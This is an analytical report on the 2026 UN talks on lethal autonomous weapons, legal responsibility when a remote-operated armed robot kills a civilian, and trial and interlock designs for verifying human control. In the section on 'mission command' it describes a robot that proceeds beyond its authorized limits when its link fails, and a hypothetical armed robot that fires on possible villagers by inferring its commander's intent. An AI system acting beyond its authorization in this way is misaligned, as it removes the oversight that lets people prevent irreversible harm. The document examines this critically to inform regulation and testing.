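The June 2026 draft did not count weapons as autonomous when the personnel involved determine "the specific target or group of targets". The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained this wording before the group adopted its report in September, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A specific group is one that the personnel have identified themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the system decides which objects belong to it, the system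 can still count as autonomous.

On that reading, an operator who marks four soldiers on the screen and lets the gun engage them one after another has probably determined a specific group. An operator who draws a rectangle on a map and lets the robot fire at anyone inside it has not, although both operators could truthfully say they chose the targets.

The chair also said that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of doing", and that the group had rejected wording based on what it was designed for. This is stricter than the American phrase "intended to only engage". DevDroid's representative said the company could enable automatic fire. If that takes only a setting, the Droid might count as capable of autonomous attack even while its operator approves every shot. The argument for counting it is weaker if the company would first have to write and install new software. The chair's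 explanation doesn't settle how to treat a robot with both modes.

In another United Nations transcript, a delegate objected to a draft that required people to determine "the moment of engagement" as well as the target. The delegate argued that people have already made the critical judgement once they have chosen a specific target. That argument is reasonable for a missile flying towards a tank, but much less so for a robot that waits 20 seconds for a clear shot at a man who may surrender in the meantime.

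### The expert group's report of September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, after three years of work. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) confirmed that the convention's 128 parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use. The text is not binding, and it was not yet public two days after its adoption, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

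In den Bosch summarised the report the following week, according to the automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. It also includes risk-reduction measures and provisions on responsibility.

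The wording on control had been among the hardest to agree on. The June draft called for an appropriate level of human judgement and control but added that this did not mean constant direct control. It also called for a human to ensure the "assessment of legal obligations". Sari points out that this could mean a person must make each assessment, or only that a person must answer for how it is made. A robot that needs a person's approval to fire could satisfy either reading, while one that fires unless a person vetoes it might satisfy only the second.

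Earlier drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States, Russia and Israel opposed it in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The US delegation said that the phrase was new, that IHL did not require it and that states understood such terms differently. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes a consultation at which a few observers asked the chair for stronger wording to make clear that people must always retain judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions.

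According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair moved the paragraphs on the role of the human to an informal session on the evening of 3 September, with a day and a half left. He had also changed a requirement to ensure that people understand a weapon into a requirement to ensure that they can understand it. The new requirement is easier to meet, since a weapon can be understandable to an operator who was never trained on it.

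Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the wording on human judgement and control but reported that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the report. The final version dropped references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The omission of design matters for a tablet-run robot because its designers decide much of what the operator can see and stop. The omission of traceability also matters because, without a record of what the screen showed, nobody can check afterwards what the operator verified.

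### The November conference and the states' positions

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The states gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. The group is to recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take, and a binding protocol remains possible, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet. Because the convention works by consensus, a single state can block a proposal.

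Around 100 countries supported binding rules, and Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal treaty negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. At the September preparatory meeting, Austria argued that humans must always remain in control and that a patchwork of national interpretations would undermine the law. The differences between the British and American definitions lend some support to the second point. But a treaty that kept a vague phrase such as "appropriate control" would give the phrase more legal force while still leaving states free to interpret it differently.

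The ICRC regretted the outcome. According to Anews, it urged states to adopt a binding instrument that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict all other autonomous weapons. A ban on targeting people would cover the bridge robot with its countdown, but probably not a teleoperated gun, even if its operator could see very little.

The United States prefers national guidelines to binding international rules and sought flexibility in the September text, including on human judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. One serious argument for its position is that requiring direct human control of every shot could outlaw automatic missile defences, which have to react faster than people can. The directive also shows that national rules can contain real obligations. But an enemy or a foreign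 civilian has little way of checking how the Pentagon applies the word "appropriate".

Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with IHL but that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. It saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. They might do so if they identified targets more accurately than frightened soldiers do. But if each state decides for itself what counts as control, a ten-second veto could qualify as easily as a careful approval, and other states would have no agreed standard for objecting. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, says that Russia led the opposition in November and used delaying tactics, while American diplomats sought a text everyone could accept. It lists Ukraine among the states that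 supported a new protocol or were open to one, and Britain among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

Turkey joined the September consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. It stated for the record that references to human judgement and control should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. This is hard to dispute for driving, since a robot can follow a road without anyone steering it. Turkey also wanted to keep autonomous functions, including navigation and "self-protection", within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. For a ground robot, self-protection could mean backing away from a drone, shooting it down, or firing at an approaching man who may be trying to surrender.

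## Who is responsible when the robot fires at the wrong person

A tracked robot with a machine gun is watching a road outside a village at dusk, and its gun fires only when the operator approves. The software draws a box labelled "person" round a figure 250 metres away. The link is weak, the video is blurred, and the operator can see only that the man is carrying something long. With the 6-degree thermal camera from the earlier example, nobody could reliably tell a rifle from a shovel at that distance. The operator presses "approve" after four seconds, and the burst kills a farmer carrying a shovel.

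In this invented case, no friendly soldiers were in danger. A drone crew overhead could have described the man within 20 seconds, but the operator did not ask. The operator is the obvious person to blame, but his commander, the officials who tested and approved the robot, its manufacturer and the state may also be responsible. The law sets a different test for each.

### The operator

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that this excludes recklessness, where someone foresees a harm and accepts the risk, and that the ICC kept to this strict reading in the Katanga case.

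The operator committed a war crime if he recognised the spade and fired anyway, but not if he honestly took the farmer for a soldier, however careless he was. The hard case is an operator who fired thinking the man was probably a soldier but possibly a farmer. On the strict reading, the ICC could not convict him. Additional Protocol I is broader here, because it punishes "wilful" attacks on civilians, and the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Galić case that this includes reckless ones. But *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) points out that the Protocol's crime requires death or serious injury, while the Rome Statute punishes the attack itself. If the burst had missed the farmer, only the Rome Statute's crime could apply.

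Even recklessness may be hard to prove. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an article by the legal scholar Marta Bo, who argues that a recklessness standard would often not be enough to convict people who share targeting with a machine, because the machine changes what they are aware of. An operator can accept a risk only if he has noticed it, and automation bias may stop him from noticing. This is a good argument for an operator on his first watch, but a much weaker one for an operator who has already dismissed 30 false alerts on the same road that week.

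Remote approval makes the act itself easy to prove, since the system can record who pressed the button and when. If the robot fires unless the operator vetoes it, there may be no act at all. Bo has asked whether failing to stop an unlawful attack can be a war crime, according to the Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*. Opinio Juris suggests that a person can commit a crime by omission only where the crime requires a result, which would make the Rome Statute's version hard to apply to an operator who let a countdown run out.

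But approval makes the operator's state of mind harder to prove. He can say that the software marked the man and that he believed it, and the box on the recording supports him. The four seconds suggest he was careless, but they don't show that he knew the man was a civilian.

An operator who made an honest mistake is more likely to face military discipline, or a national charge such as negligent homicide, than a war crimes trial. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. US Central Command found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict. It did not find that they had committed a war crime, because it concluded that none of them knew the building was a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, and none faced criminal charges.

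### The commander

Commanders can be guilty of crimes their subordinates commit. The core of the test is whether the commander failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent those crimes (*Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?*, Oxford Political Review, 2026). A prosecutor must also show that the commander had effective control over the subordinates and knew, or under the Rome Statute should have known, about the crimes.

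Rethinking SLIC, a legal research project, notes that command responsibility requires an underlying crime, so it may fail if the person who carried out the attack had no guilty mind. The project makes this point about robots, but the point applies equally to an operator who made an honest mistake. If the operator committed no war crime, his commander cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one, even if the commander trained him badly and gave him four screens to watch.

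A commander can still be guilty of a crime because of the orders he gives. On the road in the earlier base-rate example, there are 25 civilians for every attacker. If the commander tells the crew to approve every box around a person, about 96% of the people they shoot at will be civilians. Under the Rome Statute, a person can commit a crime through someone who is innocent, and intent includes knowing that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events. If the commander knew who used the road, a prosecutor would have a strong case against him and perhaps none against the operator.

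Remote operation helps prove what the commander knew. In an ordinary firefight, he may learn what happened from his soldiers hours later, but with a robot he may have been watching the same drone feed as the operator from the command post. Reports of earlier false alerts would also show that he had warning. Without such records, he can claim that he relied on the operator to check each target, which the approval rule gave him reason to expect.

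### Testers, reviewers and the manufacturer

The officials who approved the robot are much less directly involved in the shooting. Careless testing is not a war crime, and under the Rome Statute a person is liable for assisting a crime only if they did so for the purpose of facilitating it. If the officials tested the detector on a range with only soldiers in view and never learned how crews would react to villagers, they may have failed badly at their jobs, but any penalty would be administrative.

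International texts describe what such officials should do. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, the expert group on autonomous weapons, calls for realistic simulations, measures against automation bias, and a new review when a modification significantly affects how a weapon identifies targets. But the robot on the village road falls outside the draft's definition of an autonomous weapon because its operator has an "approve" button.

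That button can also make testing less strict. A reviewer may accept a mediocre detector because they expect a person to catch its errors, while the operator assumes the army would not have issued a detector that makes many mistakes.

Under the traditional rule, as Matthias describes it in *The responsibility gap* (2004), the operator is responsible when a machine works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible when it does not. By that rule the manufacturer in this case has a good defence, because the software was meant to mark people and the farmer was a person. If the company's brochure had said that the software identified enemy soldiers, the same box around the farmer would have been a fault. The loose descriptions of DevDroid's people mode would therefore matter in a dispute, especially if the company had written them.

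A warning can also protect the manufacturer. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argues that if a manufacturer clearly acknowledges that a weapon may attack the wrong target, responsibility passes to those who send it into battle anyway. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from technological disasters, is more critical of this transfer. It describes AI providers who disclaim responsibility for downstream harm while the "human in the loop" becomes liable. Its example is a nurse blamed for not catching a chatbot's dangerous recommendation.

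The farmer's family would struggle to test any of this in court. Relatives of passengers killed when the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and the makers of the ship's Aegis combat system. A US appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 (*Koohi v. United States*), largely because US law bars such claims over wartime combat. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap*, which is about fully autonomous weapons, finds obstacles to accountability in both criminal and civil law. It adds that even a successful claim might not deter future harm or give victims a sense of justice.

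### The state

The shot is easiest to attribute to the state. Under the general rules of state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders. This applies whether the operator fired by hand, approved a cue or failed to veto one, and no individual needs to have had a guilty mind.

The family, or more likely another state acting on its behalf, would still have to show that the shooting broke a rule. The death of a civilian does not prove this by itself, because a reasonable mistake can be lawful. The best argument would be that the crew failed in its duty to verify the target. Remote approval helps to prove this, because the system's clock shows how little time the operator took before firing without asking the drone crew.

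Additional Protocol I and customary law also require states to prevent and suppress violations. Researchers from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, call the neglect of this duty a major gap in the debate on autonomous weapons in a report for the ICRC (2023). The duty would require the army to investigate the farmer's death and correct what caused it, even if no court convicted anybody.

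A state can also pay without accepting that it broke the law. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting liability. A payment of this kind may be the most realistic outcome for the farmer's relatives, though it would not tell them why he died.

### Is there a responsibility gap when a person presses the button?

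Some philosophers think autonomous machines can cause deaths for which nobody is responsible. Matthias starts from the idea that responsibility requires control, which means a person must know the relevant facts, be free to decide, and have alternatives to choose from. A machine that learns while in use changes its own behaviour, so at some point its maker can no longer predict what it will do and its operator can no longer control it. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap.

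Sparrow applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who should be tried for the crime. Its programmers could not predict this decision, and the officer who sent the aircraft did not control what it decided. Punishing the machine would be meaningless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own but are not fully responsible for what they do. He argues that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for each death, so using these weapons would be wrong.

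Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids the problem "in the short-to-medium term", but gives two reasons why it may return. Faster combat and jammed links will push armies to remove the human, and even a human who makes the final decision may depend on information from an AI. His example is a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons that mark friends and enemies. Sparrow doubts that we can hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong.

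The operator in the farmer's case was in a better position than that pilot. He could see that the picture was poor, so he knew he had not identified the man. He was free to decide and could have waited. By Matthias's own conditions, he is responsible for firing without finding out who the man was.

Matthias describes a technician on Earth who drives a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. An operator with blurred, delayed video might claim the same excuse, but his poor view was a reason to hold fire, since no soldiers were depending on the gun.

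If the screen instead shows only an icon labelled "enemy soldier", and the operator has orders to fire within five seconds, he no longer has a reason to doubt the label or a real chance to check it. He then bears very little responsibility, and most of it falls on the people who chose that screen and gave that order. This differs from Sparrow's responsibility gap because those people could foresee the result.

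A gap in criminal guilt remains, because there may be no person who has the state of mind that the crime requires. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) discusses this problem both for an algorithm acting alone and for "a human relying on an algorithm". It fits the farmer's case well if everyone made an honest mistake. The gap is hardly new, since it also arises when a sniper looking through an ordinary scope mistakes a spade for a rifle.

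Approval can nevertheless make blame harder to divide. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* suggests that responsibility for a joint decision by a human and a machine may, in some instances, be harder to apportion than responsibility for a fully autonomous weapon's decision. When an autonomous weapon goes wrong, attention turns to whoever deployed it. After the farmer's death, however, everyone involved can blame someone else, as in the hypothetical surrender case.

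*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, one of several replies to the gap argument, calls the argument's picture of the machine incoherent because it treats a weapon as making real decisions without being responsible for them. This reply works well for today's detectors, which classify pixels by rules that people trained and tested, but a court could not use it to decide which of those people to charge.

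Champagne and Tonkens make a more practical proposal in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. A person of sufficiently high standing would accept a "blank check" of responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. For the village road, a general could sign for the detector's known error rate before the robot left the depot. Sparrow's worry about punishing officers for what they could not control would then be much weaker, since the general volunteered. He would probably also ask harder questions about the detector. Signing would not establish criminal intent, though, so he would be risking his career rather than prison.

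*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. The second claim is easier to accept when a lift is delayed than when a farmer is killed. Even after a death, the lack of a guilty person would be tolerable if somebody explained what had happened, compensated the family and repaired the fault. According to *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish between having nobody to blame, nobody who can explain why the harm happened, and nobody who was in a position to prevent it. An army can deal with the last two problems even where criminal law can do nothing about the first.

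### The moral crumple zone

Too much blame can also fall on one person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for something he or she barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the relevant tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They shut off needed pumps, and the press blamed human error. Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but they were misled by a control room that other people had designed.

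The village road case more closely resembles a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Within days, the public had seen video of the driver looking down before the impact, and the local police chief had said that Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was off. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

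Elish does not claim that this always happens. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians could not tell that it had malfunctioned, and the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiries. Elish limits her argument to public blame and does not analyse legal liability.

An army that names the operator as the one who decides, when he can't really decide, is setting him up as a "crumple zone" to absorb the blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* identifies this danger especially where the "human in the loop" only rubber-stamps decisions. That criticism is partly fair in the farmer's case. The operator could choose to wait, zoom out or call the drone crew, but he had no control over the camera, the weak connection, the label on the box or how many robots he had to watch.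 If his commander had also criticised him the day before for being slow, an inquiry that examined only the four seconds would miss much of the cause.

Soldiers can reply that armies, unlike taxi companies, have a clear chain of command. The operator is responsible for his shot, the commander for the order and the training, and each superior for the level below. Sparrow reports that armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for autonomous weapons, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots agrees in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that chains of command must always be human, but says that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

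The chain of command is a good safeguard when superiors use it to examine their own decisions. It also has a practical advantage over civilian companies, because an army can discipline a colonel for poor training without proving a crime. But the people who run the inquiry may have chosen the robot or written the orders, and blaming a corporal does them the least harm. The chain can also fail by clearing the operators without settling who else is responsible. After the Patriot shootdown of the British Tornado, US Central Command found that the crew had followed its procedures, which left open who should answer for the procedures.

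One remedy is to divide responsibility before the robot goes out. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes tables that link a system's actions to interface engineers, operators, commanders and organisations. For the village road, such a table could make one officer responsible for limiting how many robots each operator watches, and another for stopping patrols when the connection is too poor.

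An inquiry can also check whether the operator's mistake was unusual. It could show 20 trained operators the recording of the farmer, mixed in with other clips, under the same time pressure. If 15 approve the shot, replacing the original operator will not prevent the next death. If only one does, the case against him is much stronger.

### The records an inquiry needs

Without records, investigators would depend on the operator's memory and on the accounts of people with something to lose. These would be the most useful records in the farmer's case:

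| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Video as the operator saw it | Whether the spade was recognisable and other people were in view |
| Cues, with labels and times | Whether the software marked a "person" or an "enemy" |
| Software version and settings | Whether this was the detector that the army had tested |
| Mode | Whether the gun needed approval or would have fired without it |
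| Link delay, lost frames and compression | How old and how blurred the picture was |
| The operator's inputs, with times | Whether he zoomed out or tried to stop the burst |
| Orders and radio messages | Whether he was under pressure to fire, and whether anybody consulted the drone crew |
| Earlier alerts and their outcomes | Whether the commander knew how often the cues were false |

The video has to come from the operator's screen. The robot's own camera file may be much sharper because it has not passed through the weak connection. If investigators play that file and the spade is clearly visible, the operator will look reckless for missing something his screen never showed. The clocks on the robot and the tablet also need to match. Otherwise, with a delay of a few tenths of a second each way, their logs can differ on whether the operator released the button before or after the farmer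 fell.

Storage is not a major obstacle, since a 12-hour watch recorded at 5 megabits a second produces about 27 gigabytes of video, which fits on a cheap memory card. Security is a stronger objection, because an enemy who captures the robot could learn from its files how the crew fights. Encrypting the files and keeping a copy at the command post would reduce that risk. An independent investigator should also hold a copy, because the unit under investigation has a motive to get rid of it.

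In *Pandora's Box*, a US Naval War College paper on armed ground robots, Shay (2010) wrote that a robot's processor often stores sensor data for later analysis. The surrender videos from the 3rd Assault Brigade and DevDroid show that Ukrainian crews keep at least some footage. But stored sensor data doesn't necessarily include what appeared on the tablet, and a published clip doesn't show whether the crew also kept a record of the cues, the mode and the timings.

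International texts do little to require record-keeping. The December draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems calls on states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may have violated international humanitarian law, but it does not require them to keep logs. At a consultation in January 2026, some participants complained that agreed language on traceability had disappeared from the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, and the final report also left it out. A defence ministry can still require specific records in its next contract for robots, without waiting for a treaty.

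## How to test a claim of human control against the design

Records of what the operator saw help only after somebody has died. Before buying a robot, a defence ministry can also run a trial to find out whether a trained crew using it would refuse a bad shot. To design the trial, it needs criteria for what counts as control.

### What the criteria make an inspector look for

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. The first, "tracking", requires the people and the machine together to respond to the relevant facts and moral reasons. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

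The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that you know something only if you would not believe it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but only by relying on the background, because most of the wolves stood in snow. Exposing the mistake would have required a different kind of photograph, such as one of a husky in snow, rather than more of the same.

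An inspector can test a robot's crew by showing them pairs of video clips that differ in one legally relevant fact. For example, a man might carry a rifle in one clip and a shovel in the other, or walk forward in one and raise his hands in the other. If the crew approves fire in 90% of the rifle clips and 85% of the shovel clips, their decisions hardly depend on what the man is carrying, even though a person made each decision.

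Tracing can fail even when everyone is competent and well-meaning. In a case that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, the programmers know the machine's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. As a result, nobody both understands the machine and feels responsible for its use. To check for this, an inspector could ask the officer who will answer for the robot to predict what percentage of false cues the crew will approve in a trial. If he says 2% and the crew approves 30%, he has accepted responsibility for a system he doesn't understand.

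Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a highly autonomous weapon could one day meet both, though they thought the robots of 2018 could not if they started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment. They also accept that a weapon may be under meaningful human control even when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack, so passing their test does not prove that the weapon's use is lawful.

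The legal scholars Boutin and Woodcock offer something closer to a checklist, although their chapter, *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control* (2024), calls meaningful human control relatively indeterminate and hard to put into practice. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, list six system characteristics from Boutin and Woodcock's work. The right-hand column shows how they apply to an armed ground robot.

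| Characteristic | What an inspector would look for |
|---|---|
| People understand how the system works in its surroundings | Operators can say what the detector misses and what the gun does when the link drops |
| People can evaluate and monitor its reliability | The unit knows how many recent cues were false in the area where it is working |
| People can check that it is usable and serviceable | Crews have refused and stopped shots with the real controls, in gloves and in sunlight |
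| Rules of use and engagement are explicit | Written orders say when the crew may fire and what it must check first |
| Objectives, targets and restrictions are precise | The robot's settings for area, time and target type match those orders |
| People can judge whether the law allows the use of force | The operator sees enough, and has enough time, to recognise a person the law protects |

A manufacturer could claim to meet most of these requirements with a manual and a training certificate. Madison and colleagues describe how army units meet them today, for example with "back briefings". Subordinates explain in detail how they will carry out a mission, and the commander corrects any misunderstandings. A robot can repeat its orders on the tablet, but that shows only that it has stored them. The ministry has to run a trial to learn what the robot and its crew do with them.

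### The proposal to replace control with command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that control is the wrong goal and propose extending "mission command" to machines. Under mission command, which most Western armies say they follow, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits, and leaves the method to them. A robot would get its orders in the same form.

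Critics of requiring constant human supervision have a good practical argument. If control depends on a continuous link, the enemy can break it by jamming, and if a person must oversee every action, the army loses much of the speed it wanted from autonomy. These critics also argue that the accountability gap is only apparent, because a human decision always leads to a weapon's deployment and armies already assign responsibility through the chain of command.

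Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, also wants American policy to define human judgment across the whole engagement and not focus too narrowly on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) goes further, calling the requirement for a person to approve every lethal engagement "effectively dead" after Ukraine. It would hold commanders responsible for the program they select and the area they mark on a map.

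The disagreement is partly about what "meaningful human control" means. One of the people who originated the concept, writing for the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, complains that people have misunderstood the term and says it refers to processes and rules, not physical control of the weapon. Hepworth and colleagues also grant that it needn't mean teleoperation. But they read it as requiring a person who can follow what the system is doing and intervene, and their proposal drops that requirement whenever the robot acts within its delegated authority.

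The paper's only worked example is a fictional robot that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back if a detour adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The robot asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway because the commander's intent was to save the soldier. The commander approves the detour after the robot has already completed part of it.

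That is sensible behaviour for an ambulance. But suppose the robot has a machine gun and orders to stop vehicles at a river crossing, and to report before firing at anything else. Six people arrive on foot, the link drops, and the robot decides that the commander's intent was to keep the enemy from crossing, so it fires. If they are villagers, the commander's approval or regret ten minutes later makes no difference to them, because gunfire can't be reversed the way a vehicle's movement can.

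A claim of human command can also hide how many decisions people no longer make. Suppose one order leads to 40 engagements and nobody looks at any of the targets. The army can still truthfully say that a human commanded all 40, and a named officer will answer for the order, so the tracing condition may be met. Soldiers in a human platoon under the same order would have looked, and they could have recognised a surrender that the order didn't mention. Mission command relies on subordinates being able to do this, and Hepworth and colleagues' example doesn't test whether a robot can.

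The case for command is strong for driving, carrying and scouting. For shooting at people, command is a useful addition because good orders about area, time and targets leave the operator fewer doubtful cases, but it doesn't replace the check on each target. An army that relies on command alone should have to show that the robot recognises the exceptions itself, which is a harder test than any in the next table.

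### Six tests and their pass conditions

The figures in this table are illustrative. An army would have to set its own before the trial, because afterwards it would be tempted to choose figures the robot has already met.

| Test | What the testers do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| False cues | Mix wrong cues into realistic video without telling the crew which they are | Crews approve fewer than 5% of wrong cues and at least 90% of right ones |
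| Timed refusals | Repeat the test with 45, 15 and 5 seconds per cue | The crew still passes at the shortest time its orders allow |
| Stop on a degraded link | Add delay and lost messages while the gun is firing on a range | No more than five rounds leave the barrel after the operator releases the trigger |
| Link cut | Cut the link during tracking, after approval and during a burst | No new burst starts, a burst under way ends within 0.3 seconds, and the approval lapses |
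| Several robots | Raise alerts on two, three and four robots at once | The crew refuses as large a share of wrong cues as with one robot, and waiting robots hold fire |
| Mode change | Try to enable automatic fire from every account, by restarting the robot and by installing an update | Only the authorised person succeeds, the screen shows the mode, and the robot records the change |

The false-cue test matters most because it measures the operator's judgement directly, whereas a working "refuse" button shows only that the operator can refuse. The crew also has to approve lawful targets during the test. Otherwise, an operator who refused everything would get a perfect score, even though doing the same in combat would leave the soldiers in the trench without support.

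A demonstration with five or six false cues would prove very little. If crews approved 5% of false cues, the chance of no wrong approvals among 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So 59 false cues without a wrong approval are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 5%. If there is one wrong approval, the same claim requires 93 false cues with no other wrong approvals. An operator who approves 60% of false cues would approve about 35 of the 59 and fail quickly.

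The proportion of false cues also matters, because crews check an unreliable detector more carefully. To reproduce a detector with 2% false cues, the test has to mix the 59 false cues into a total of about 2,950. At 15 seconds per cue, checking them all takes a little over 12 hours, or about 75 minutes for each of ten operators. Using ten operators also makes it harder for one very careful person's results to hide the others' mistakes, though the testers should still look at each person's score.

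Airports test screeners with software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A robot unit could test its operators the same way during quiet watches, but only with the gun disconnected, because a wrong approval would otherwise fire it.

The timed test shows how the army's own orders affect crews' judgement. If crews refuse nearly all false cues when they have 45 seconds but only half when they have five, the robot is under human control in an open field but largely outside it in a street, where crews have less time to decide. An order not to fire on cues that allow only five seconds may fix this without any change to the robot.

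In the stop test, the testers should count rounds at the muzzle rather than rely on the tablet's log. A gun firing 850 rounds a minute fires five in about 0.35 seconds, which is long enough for ordinary command latency but not for a stalled link. The operator's reaction time adds to the delay, so the testers should also have a target figure drop its weapon in mid-burst and count every round fired after that moment.

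A test with several robots should show how many a crew can control. If crews pass with two robots and fail with three, the limit is two, regardless of what a fan-out formula predicts.

### Hardware interlocks and software settings

An interlock is a physical device that keeps a machine from acting unless a condition is met. Many remote weapon stations operate the trigger with a solenoid, an electromagnet that moves when current flows. If the wire to the solenoid runs through a key switch and somebody turns the key to "off", no software on the robot can fire the gun.

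A software setting is a stored value, such as "approval required: yes", that the program checks before firing the gun. It can express rules that a key can't, such as that an approval expires after two seconds or that the gun may not fire towards a certain village. But it works only if the program reads it correctly and the value stays unchanged. An update can reset it to a different default, someone can turn it off in a menu, and an intruder or a programming error can change it without anyone noticing.

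The Therac-25 radiation machine shows the difference between hardware and software safeguards. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent protective circuits. The manufacturer left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Investigators later found that the Therac-20's software contained one of the same errors, but on that machine the error had only blown fuses because the hardware stopped the beam.

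On a distant robot, a key switch can make the gun safe for the drive out, but it can't be used to authorize each shot because nobody is there to turn it. The designer needs an interlock that the operator can release by radio. One option is a small separate circuit, between the robot's computer and the solenoid, that closes only while it receives coded messages from the operator's handset. The robot's computer doesn't have the code, so the detection software can aim the gun and send a request to fire, but it can't fire.

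The handset needs the same separation. On a touch screen, the tablet's software detects whether someone has touched the "fire" button, so an update could make the tablet send the command without a touch. If a physical trigger is wired directly to the chip that creates the coded message, someone has to pull it before the gun can fire. This is another reason to prefer a hand controller to a bare tablet.

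Even a perfect interlock guarantees only the claim about cause, that the gun won't fire unless the operator acts. The operator can still approve a wrong cue, and tracking software can still swing the gun to another man while the trigger is down. The interlock's place in the firing sequence also matters. In the second Patriot shooting, standby kept the system from being ready to fire but didn't block each shot separately, so one order removed the protection.

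An inspector should trace the wiring from the trigger to the solenoid and look for ways to bypass the interlock. Military equipment often has a "battle short", a switch that overrides safety devices so that a fault doesn't disable the machine in combat. This can be reasonable for an overheating radar, but on a robot's gun it could remove the human from the firing circuit. The inspector therefore needs to find out who can reach the switch and what stays connected when it is on.

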